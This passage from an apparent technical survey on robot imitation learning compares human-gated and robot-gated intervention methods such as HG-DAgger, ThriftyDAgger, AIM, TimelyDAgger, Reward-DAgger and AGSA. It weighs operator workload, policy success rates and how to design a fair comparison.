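In the 96-robot study, each training chunk is 30 frames, or one second, of purely human actions, so a 60-frame intervention has 31 possible starting points. If the hesitation filter drops the first five starting points, 26 remain, and the first five human actions are never used in training because every remaining chunk begins after them.

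Those five frames may contain only fumbling, but if the operator reacted well, they contain the start of the correction, made from the exact state the policy had brought the robot to. A smoother interface is better than a longer filter because it prevents bad frames without removing good ones.

Some training examples are also lost at the end of the intervention. No chunk can start in the last 29 frames, because it would run past the hand-back. Those frames still supply actions for earlier chunks, but the policy never trains on the camera images from them. If the operator lets go the instant the recovery is complete, the images from almost all of its last second go unused. Holding on for one more second would fix this. If the operator stays in control until the run ends, the study's rule accepts shorter chunks at the end and nothing is lost.

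Frequent switching reduces the number of usable examples for the same reason. Before the filter, two interventions of 40 frames yield 22 starting points (11 each), while a single intervention of 80 frames yields 51. A lower exit threshold that merges two short interventions into one could more than double the usable examples, even if the human spent no more time in control.

The filter applies only after a takeover, so if an operator holds the robot still for half a second before pressing the hand-back button, that pause stays in the training data.

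## Should the robot ask for help instead?

A robot that asks for help frees its operator to do other work between requests, which is a large practical advantage. It is much less clear that a policy learns more from each human action when software decides when the human takes over, because most comparisons with human gating either gave the two methods different amounts of human data or replaced the person with a program.

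### What watching costs

A human gate works only while someone is watching, and only if they notice trouble in time. Hoque and colleagues measured the burden with ten people, each of whom supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and took over when they saw fit. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime told them that a robot needed help. The table gives averages per session:

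| Method | Interventions | Successful insertions | Card pairs found | Time spent steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s |

The HG-DAgger participants also had to watch whenever they weren't steering. Their sessions lasted 793 seconds on average, partly because displaying all three robots slowed the simulator.

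Participants reported more mental load and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two. SafeDAgger interrupted them so often, and in such similar situations, that they made little progress with the cards. A robot that keeps asking for help in similar situations can therefore be as tiresome as one that never asks. The study measured how well people and robots worked together during the session, so it doesn't show which interventions would have trained the best policy.

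### What people notice

People also catch failures that software misses. In Hoque and colleagues' ring task, all 83 training runs succeeded with HG-DAgger, compared with 76 of 86 with the robot-gated ThriftyDAgger. On a block-stacking task, 124 of 125 runs succeeded with HG-DAgger and 111 of 120 with ThriftyDAgger. The ThriftyDAgger runs had more human steering, so the failures probably happened because the software requested help too late or not at all.

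In a driving-simulator example from Cai and colleagues, the car ahead suddenly turns right and the expert takes over, but the disagreement within an ensemble of networks stays below the threshold for requesting help. On a later curve, the disagreement crosses that threshold and triggers a request, although the policy is driving well. Xue, An and Yan note in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (2025) that a dangerous area may stop registering as uncertain after the robot has visited it a few times.

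Training a gate to copy people's takeovers can also make it request help unnecessarily. In another of Xue and colleagues' examples, such a gate requests help while the car is driving safely near a hazard, probably because the people it learned from were overcautious there.

A person who decides to take over also knows what the robot was just doing. Someone alerted by a chime has to look up from another task and work out what has gone wrong before steering. Hoque and colleagues' training experiments left out some of this delay, because the simulator paused until the operator pressed a key. A robot holding a cable could often pause too, but a car in traffic couldn't.

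### How four gates decide

ThriftyDAgger calls the operator if a state is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, as HG-DAgger does for doubt, but it averages the variances, so variances of 0.03 and 0.04 give a novelty of 0.035. Risk is the estimated chance of failure, which ThriftyDAgger also uses to decide when to return control. The risk check is meant to catch bottlenecks, such as a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder, which the networks may have encountered often without learning to handle.

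The team sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software chooses each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above it. The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person then stays in control. In 10,000 steps of training on the ring task, a 1% budget led to 84 interventions averaging 49 actions each, so the person was in control about 42% of the time.

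The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), by Cai and colleagues, learns to predict when the expert would step in. The expert chooses when to take over in the first one or two runs. From those recordings, the software trains a network to score how objectionable an action is in a given state:

- The expert's own action has a target score of −1.
- The action the robot would have taken there has a target score of +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set tolerance.

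A second part of the training passes scores back to earlier states, so the score can rise before the mistake happens. In the experiments, the robot asks for help when its score is in the top 5% of the current policy's scores on stored states.

Scores fall as the policy becomes more like the expert, and Cai and colleagues expect this to make requests rarer. But a threshold set at the top 5% falls with the scores. If the human's share of control shrinks, something else must be part of the reason, such as shorter interventions or new states that are easier than the stored ones.

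AIM also assumes that people object to single actions that differ from their own. The operators whom Teegavarapu and colleagues observed reacted mainly to a lack of progress, so a gate that predicts disagreement over single actions may not predict when real operators take over.

TimelyDAgger, the gate that Zhao and colleagues developed, monitors the features, a long list of numbers, that one part of the VLA passes to another. The first part interprets the camera images and the instruction, and the second generates the actions. Zhao and colleagues chose this point because unfamiliar images can set off an alarm before help is needed, and inconsistent actions may appear only after the policy has produced a wrong one.

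The software uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these features vary across the demonstrations. The alarm score measures how much of the current features those directions can't reproduce. If the features from the demonstrations all lay close to a flat sheet, the score would be the distance from that sheet. The robot asks for help when the score exceeds a threshold, which the software initially sets from successful runs.

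After each takeover, the expert's first few actions determine whether the threshold changes for the next run:

new threshold = old threshold × exp(−b × y)

Here b is the step size. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so y is 1 and the threshold falls. If the expert does what the policy would have done anyway, the request probably came too early, so y is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise y is 0. With b at 0.1, a threshold of 10 would fall to about 9 after a late request and rise to about 11 after an early one. This adjustment improved the trained policies on the two tasks where the team tested it.

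The adjustment could go wrong with operators who follow Hu and colleagues' rule of returning to a familiar state before every correction. Their first movement would often undo the robot's last one, even after a timely request, so the threshold would keep falling and the robot would ask for help more and more often.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, base their gate on progress. A general-purpose reward model takes in the video and the written instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The robot asks for help in two situations:

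- Progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 steps and is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that period. This can happen when the robot drops an object.
- Progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 steps. This can happen when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

The software measures the trend with Spearman's rank correlation between progress and time. The correlation has to be below −0.9 in the first case and below 0 in the second.

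Of the four gates, this one is closest to the stalled-progress model of human takeovers. It doesn't depend on the policy, so the team could retrain the policy without recalibrating the gate. They used the same settings on four simulated tasks, where a policy acted as the expert, and on four real ones, where a person gave the corrections. On the real tasks, the success rate rose by 10 to 20 percentage points over two rounds of training, although each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

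Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gate reacts only after a failure has begun to show, and that failed grasps can continue for several seconds before it asks for help. It may therefore have the same problem with late takeovers as a human gate. They compared it only with other robot gates, so the experiments can't show whether a person would have done better.

### How they compare with human gating

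The other three gates do have comparisons with human gating. The table gives the success rates of the trained policies without help, along with the number of human or expert actions collected during interactive training:

| Experiment | Who supervised | Human-gated success | Robot-gated success | Actions, human-gated | Actions, robot-gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoque and colleagues, ring on cylinder | Person | 57% | 73% | 1,705 | 4,153 |
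| Same study, block stacking | Person | 56% | 52% | 2,858 | 4,196 |
| Same study, cable routing on a real robot | Person | 67% | 80% | 301 | 347 |
| Cai and colleagues, driving | Program | 61% | 82% | 900 | 1,900 |
| Same study, grid navigation | Program | 20% | 63% | 200 | 400 |
| Zhao and colleagues, average of 15 simulated settings | Program | 47% | 70% | Equal | Equal |

ThriftyDAgger did better on the ring task, but with 2.4 times as many human actions. On block stacking, it also had more human actions but did slightly worse. The cable-routing gap was two attempts out of 15, which could easily be chance. Hoque and colleagues conclude that their gate's interventions are as informative as those a person chooses. The results are consistent with this when comparing whole interventions, but they don't show that the policy learned as much from each action.

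Cai and colleagues gave each method a budget of 2,000 steps of expert involvement. Every step counted under human gating, because the expert had to watch throughout, while only the steps in which the expert acted counted under AIM. This is a reasonable way to measure attention, but it gave AIM about twice as many expert actions as HG-DAgger.

For a more even comparison, they also trained new policies from scratch on equal numbers of expert actions, collected either with AIM or with PVP, a human-gated method. Success was nearly the same for both. AIM's advantage in the driving experiment may therefore come mostly from getting more expert actions for the same amount of attention.

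Cai and colleagues used a trained neural network as the human expert in all their experiments, and they acknowledge that they tested no real people. The network decided when to step in by comparing its action with the robot's, and AIM learns from the same comparison, so the network's interventions are easier for AIM to imitate than a real person's would be.

Zhao and colleagues did keep the number of expert actions equal. In 12 of their 15 simulated settings, the human-gated policy did worse than one trained on complete demonstrations. But they simulated human gating with the same failure rule as in the drawer task, which brings in the expert late by design, so the result is weak evidence about an operator who sees a mistake coming.

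Robot gating didn't always help either. Diff-DAgger, another robot gate in the same experiments, has the robot ask for help when the policy's training loss is high for its proposed action. It did worse than complete demonstrations in 8 of the 15 settings, while TimelyDAgger did better than them in all 15.

On the physical cable-insertion task, again with equal numbers of expert actions, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate, followed by human gating and then complete demonstrations. Human gating beat demonstrations here, unlike in most of the simulated settings, and this gives a reason to doubt that the failure rule represents real supervision well. Zhao and colleagues attribute human gating's lower success rate than TimelyDAgger's to late takeovers. However, the success rates come from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials for each method, so they could reflect a favorable choice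 of trials.

### Letting people judge the requests

Xue and colleagues train the gate on people's opinions of its requests. In their method, Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), each request produces three things:

1. The person judges whether the situation was worth interrupting them for.
2. They control the robot for a fixed number of steps.
3. They say whether this intervention went better than their previous one.

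A separate gating policy learns from these answers to estimate whether asking for help in a given state will be worthwhile in the long run. The person doesn't have to watch the robot between requests, and can judge each request without having to react immediately.

The robot's own policy learns from a penalty just before each intervention, as in RLIF, and doesn't copy the person's actions.

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in a driving simulator with students who knew little or nothing about the simulator. The software added random delays and changes of speed to imitate driving over a poor connection. Every interactive method in the table had 20,000 steps of training, and the second column counts both watching and steering:

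| Method | Steps that involved the person | Success on new roads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 40% |
| RLIF, human-gated | 20,000 | 19% |
| PVP, human-gated | 20,000 | 17% |
| BCVA, robot-gated | 12,900 | 6% |
| Failure Detection, robot-gated | 9,400 | 0% |
| EnsembleDAgger, robot-gated | 17,300 | 0% |

With real people, human gating beat three of the four robot gates, even though the participants were inexperienced and the controls lagged. The methods differ in how the policy learns, so the gates can't explain the whole ranking. The comparison between AGSA and RLIF is the most useful because both use the same kind of penalty, but AGSA also learned from the participants' judgments.

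Participants rated the concentration that AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for RLIF and 4.5 for PVP. They rated their anxiety at 2.0 with AGSA, 4.3 with RLIF and 3.5 with PVP. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower stress partly to people not being directly responsible for accidents, though someone still has to be responsible for a real car.

### When either side can switch

In AIM, the expert controls the gate for the first run or two, and the software controls it afterwards. Xue and colleagues' participants could refuse a request for help. Neither method is designed to let a person take over at any time while the software also monitors for trouble.

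A combined gate would put the human in control whenever either the operator chose to take over or the software triggered a handover. Suppose that an attentive operator would catch 80% of the robot's mistakes in time, and that the software would also catch 80%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of the mistakes (20% of 20%), so together they catch 96%. But an operator who relies on the software may watch less. If they look at the robot only a quarter of the time, they catch about 20% of the mistakes, and the combined rate falls to 84%.

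The operator and the software may also tend to miss the same errors. When a gripper pinches two layers of cloth, a person watching on video and software using the same camera may both miss it. Combining the two gates would also combine their false alarms, so the operator might steer more than with either gate alone.

One advantage is that each side's decisions could help improve the software. If the operator took over before any alarm, the recording would show a situation the software had missed or would have caught later. If the operator dismissed an alarm and the robot then succeeded, the alarm was probably unnecessary. These records would provide much of the information that AGSA gets by asking people directly. The system would have to record who started each intervention to tell these cases apart.

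### What a fair test would hold equal

The result of a comparison depends on which human cost the researchers hold equal. In Hoque and colleagues' ring task, each method ran for 10,000 steps:

| Cost to the person | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps spent steering | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| Steps spent watching or steering | 10,000 | 4,153 |
| Interventions | 124 | 84 |

HG-DAgger takes less human effort if only the human's actions count, but ThriftyDAgger takes less if watching counts as much as steering. ThriftyDAgger's requests also interrupt whatever else the person was doing. If each interruption takes as much attention as L steps, ThriftyDAgger requires 4,153 + 84 × L steps of attention. This reaches HG-DAgger's 10,000 when L is about 70, so robot gating saves attention here unless each interruption is very disruptive.

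HG-DAgger would take about 3,333 steps of an operator's attention per robot, less than ThriftyDAgger, if the operator could watch three robots as well as one. But the people who tried this found it cumbersome, and they couldn't watch the others closely while steering one.

Li and colleagues use a measure called return on human effort, which combines the success of the robot and the expert together with the share of runs that need help:

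return on human effort = success rate / (1 + share of runs with an intervention)

If 90% of runs succeed and 20% need an intervention, the result is 0.75. This measure is useful for comparing robot-gated methods, but it ignores the time operators spend watching, so it would make human gating appear to take less of their time than it does.

A fair test could have the same operators use both gates in random order, with the same starting policy and controls. Each condition would run until it had produced the same number of human actions, and the researchers would then test the trained policies without help to see which gate yields more useful actions. A second test could give each condition the same number of operator hours and count any other work the operator completed, as in the card game. The researchers could adjust the robot's request budget so that both conditions had the same number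 of interruptions.

Both conditions would also need the same rule for returning control to the robot. ThriftyDAgger's interventions on the ring task were more than three times as long as HG-DAgger's, so that comparison tested when interventions ended as well as when they began. Training a third group of policies on complete demonstrations with the same number of actions would show whether either gate produces better policies than demonstrations alone.
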